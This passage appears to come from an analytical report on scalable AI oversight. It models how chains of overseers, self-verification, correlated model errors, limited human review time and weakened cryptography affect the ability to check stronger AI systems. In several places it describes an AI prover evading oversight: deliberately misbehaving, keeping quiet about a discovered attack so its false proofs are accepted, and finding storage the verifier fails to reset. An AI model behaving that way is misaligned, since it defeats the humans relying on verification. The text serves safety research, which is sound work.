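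Even if the gap in general capability stays constant, oversight can become easier or harder over time, depending on how quickly each side's rating in the game rises with its capability. Suppose an overseer gains one rating point for every point of general capability, while its adversary gains half a point. If the two start out evenly matched and both become 400 points more capable, the overseer ends up 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time. If the rates are reversed, the overseer wins 24 per cent of the time. Keeping the verifier's compute in proportion to the system's therefore does not guarantee safety.

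Developers could also close a large gap in steps. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, and ratings in the game rise point for point with general capability. Suppose also that overseeing is so much easier than evading oversight that an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable adversary. The formula of Engels and colleagues then gives these results:

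| Number of steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 points | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 400 points | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 points | 95% | 58% |

Breaking the gap into steps helps a lot here, but ten steps also create more chances to fail. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable adversary, a single step would work best, and it would succeed only 0.3 per cent of the time. Chains of overseers are therefore useful only if a model can easily oversee its equals.

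The percentages for the four games already assume the best number of steps, and they are lower for larger gaps. They are calculated, not measured, because the researchers tested only single steps. In a real chain, a model that evaded oversight would oversee the next model, so one failure could make later ones more likely. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and models following that instruction may not behave like a system that has learned to deceive.

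Risk also accumulates if developers repeat the process for every new generation of models. If oversight has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each generation and a single failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of losing control passes 50 per cent after 14 generations.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) is an early example of training a verifier to keep pace with a prover. The prover wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Training worked roughly as follows:

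1. Experts graded proofs, and the verifier learned to predict the grades and describe any flaws.
2. A further model checked whether those flaws were real, because a verifier could give the right grade while making up its reasons.
3. The prover trained on the verifier's grades, and also earned rewards for assessing its own proofs accurately.
4. As the prover's proofs became harder to grade, the system checked each new proof many times. Where the checks gave a clear enough result, it became a new training example for the verifier.

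The developers could therefore improve the verifier with compute instead of additional work by experts. In the last rounds of training, automatic grades replaced all human ones. The finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But repeated checks cannot reveal an error that the verifier makes every time. The resulting wrong grades would enter the training data as reliable ones, and might go unnoticed with no people grading proofs.

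### When prover and verifier are the same model

Using the same model to generate and verify answers avoids a gap in capability. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) measures how much a model can gain by checking its own work. The model writes several answers to a question, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If 60 per cent of all its answers are correct and 70 per cent of the ones it keeps are correct, the gap between generation and verification is ten percentage points.

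In the study, a version of this gap, adjusted for how much room a model had left to improve, grew steadily with the compute used to train the model. The smallest models gained little or nothing from checking their own answers. Models of every size gained little on factual questions, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact also can't recognise the correct answer. These results suggest that more compute makes models better at catching their own honest mistakes, at least on reasoning tasks.

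*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 37 models and found that checking worked especially well when the verifier came from a different family than the model it checked. The later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, reduced what models gained from checking themselves but increased what they gained from checking models from other families.

Choosing a verifier from another model family may help less in future. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. Even after this correction, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

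Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for differences in accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model gained more from a supervisor whose knowledge differed from its own.

As models improve, a verifier can catch a smaller share of a prover's mistakes if the two models' mistakes become more alike. In an invented example, two models each get 90 per cent of questions right, and half of their mistakes coincide. When one checks the other, 5 per cent of answers are wrong and go unnoticed. Later versions get 98 per cent right, but 80 per cent of their mistakes coincide. Now 1.6 per cent of answers are wrong and go unnoticed, so users are better off, but the verifier catches only a fifth of the prover's mistakes, compared with half before. If their mistakes were independent, it would catch nearly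 all of them.

Low error rates are reassuring when mistakes are unintentional and limited in scale, but less so if a model misbehaves deliberately and its verifier tends to interpret the situation the same way, as the analysis agents did in the Hugging Face investigation.

### Human attention as the fixed resource

Cheaper compute benefits AI verifiers as well as AI provers. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A developer that spends a tenth of its AI budget on monitoring can therefore keep doing so, and its AI monitors will read more as its agents produce more, but human reviewers will not speed up at that rate.

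Suppose a company's staff have time to review 10 per cent of the work its AI systems produce. If the company's spending on AI stays the same but buys 13 times as much work each year as the year before, the same staff can review only about 0.8 per cent after one year and 0.06 per cent after two.

Each piece of work may also take longer to review as models complete longer tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks grow roughly tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. They have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

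Leike estimates that reviewing a NeurIPS paper takes about 1.2 per cent as long as writing it. At that rate, a person could review a 27-hour task in about 20 minutes. If time horizons kept growing at the same pace, a review would take more than three hours after one year and more than 30 hours after two years. The real figures could be much better or worse. A program can check the answers to METR's new tasks, so these tasks measure how much work AI systems can do where checking needs little human time, but not how long a person would need to check a task of the same length without such a program.

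Random sampling can still detect widespread misbehaviour as the number of sessions grows. If 1 per cent of sessions are bad, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether there are 100,000 sessions or 100 million. But the chance of catching a single act of sabotage falls as people review a smaller share of sessions.

Following up on alerts also takes more time as the number of sessions grows. With 13 times as many sessions, the AI auditor in the earlier example would produce 8,450 alerts instead of 650. Checking them would take a person more than 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work. The developer could have another AI system check the alerts, but then people would have to rely on that system's judgment.

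### When the prover finds better algorithms

Computational soundness protects a verifier only while the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems. More compute weakens this protection slowly, and the verifier can respond with longer keys, but a better algorithm can weaken it suddenly.

For the elliptic curves used in encryption and digital signatures, the best general attack known until recently took about 2¹²⁸ steps to break a 256-bit curve, and every two extra bits doubled the work. Users could hold off an attacker with a thousand times more compute by adding 20 bits. If an attack takes subexponential time, each extra bit eventually adds less protection than the last, so users have to lengthen their keys much faster to keep up with attackers' growing compute.

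The algorithm that researchers derived in October 2026 from the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis is of this kind. It may have no practical effect, but such results can improve quickly. Szeider calculated a threshold of 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ for the version of OpenAI's refutation in the paper's appendix. The threshold for the algorithm in the main text is much larger, at 2 to the power 10¹⁰.

Evidence of a more practical threat came in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some systems in use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the advisory's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken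 or much weaker than experts thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agency mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing.

The NSA has not published the attack, so this is an inference. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials see no immediate threat but that researchers expect attacks to improve. Valsorda thinks the official statement that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" may mean that the attack works but is still too expensive for most organisations.

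An attack on elliptic curves would affect some oversight protocols more than others. The protocol of Chiesa and colleagues relies on an oracle that signs each answer. If the signatures used a 256-bit elliptic curve and a prover could forge them, the prover could present invented human judgments as real. Developers could switch to ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard that Valsorda thinks is still sound. Protocols that rely only on fingerprints of data do not depend on elliptic curves, and Valsorda quotes nothing from the advisory about the functions that produce fingerprints. But the security of ML-DSA and of these functions is also unproven.

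Verification has one advantage over encryption, which is that a proof only has to resist forgery until the verifier has made its decision. A later discovery doesn't make an earlier check unsafe, whereas an eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and read it when a better attack appears.

The greater danger for oversight is that the prover discovers an attack first. In the NSA's case, AI companies found the weaknesses and reported them. A system trying to get false answers accepted would have a reason not to report an attack it found, and the verifier would go on accepting its proofs.

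Statistical soundness avoids this danger. Guan and colleagues achieve it by rewinding the prover, but a more capable prover may be better at finding storage that the verifier does not reset. Developers would then rely on their control of the computer instead of on an unproven mathematical assumption.
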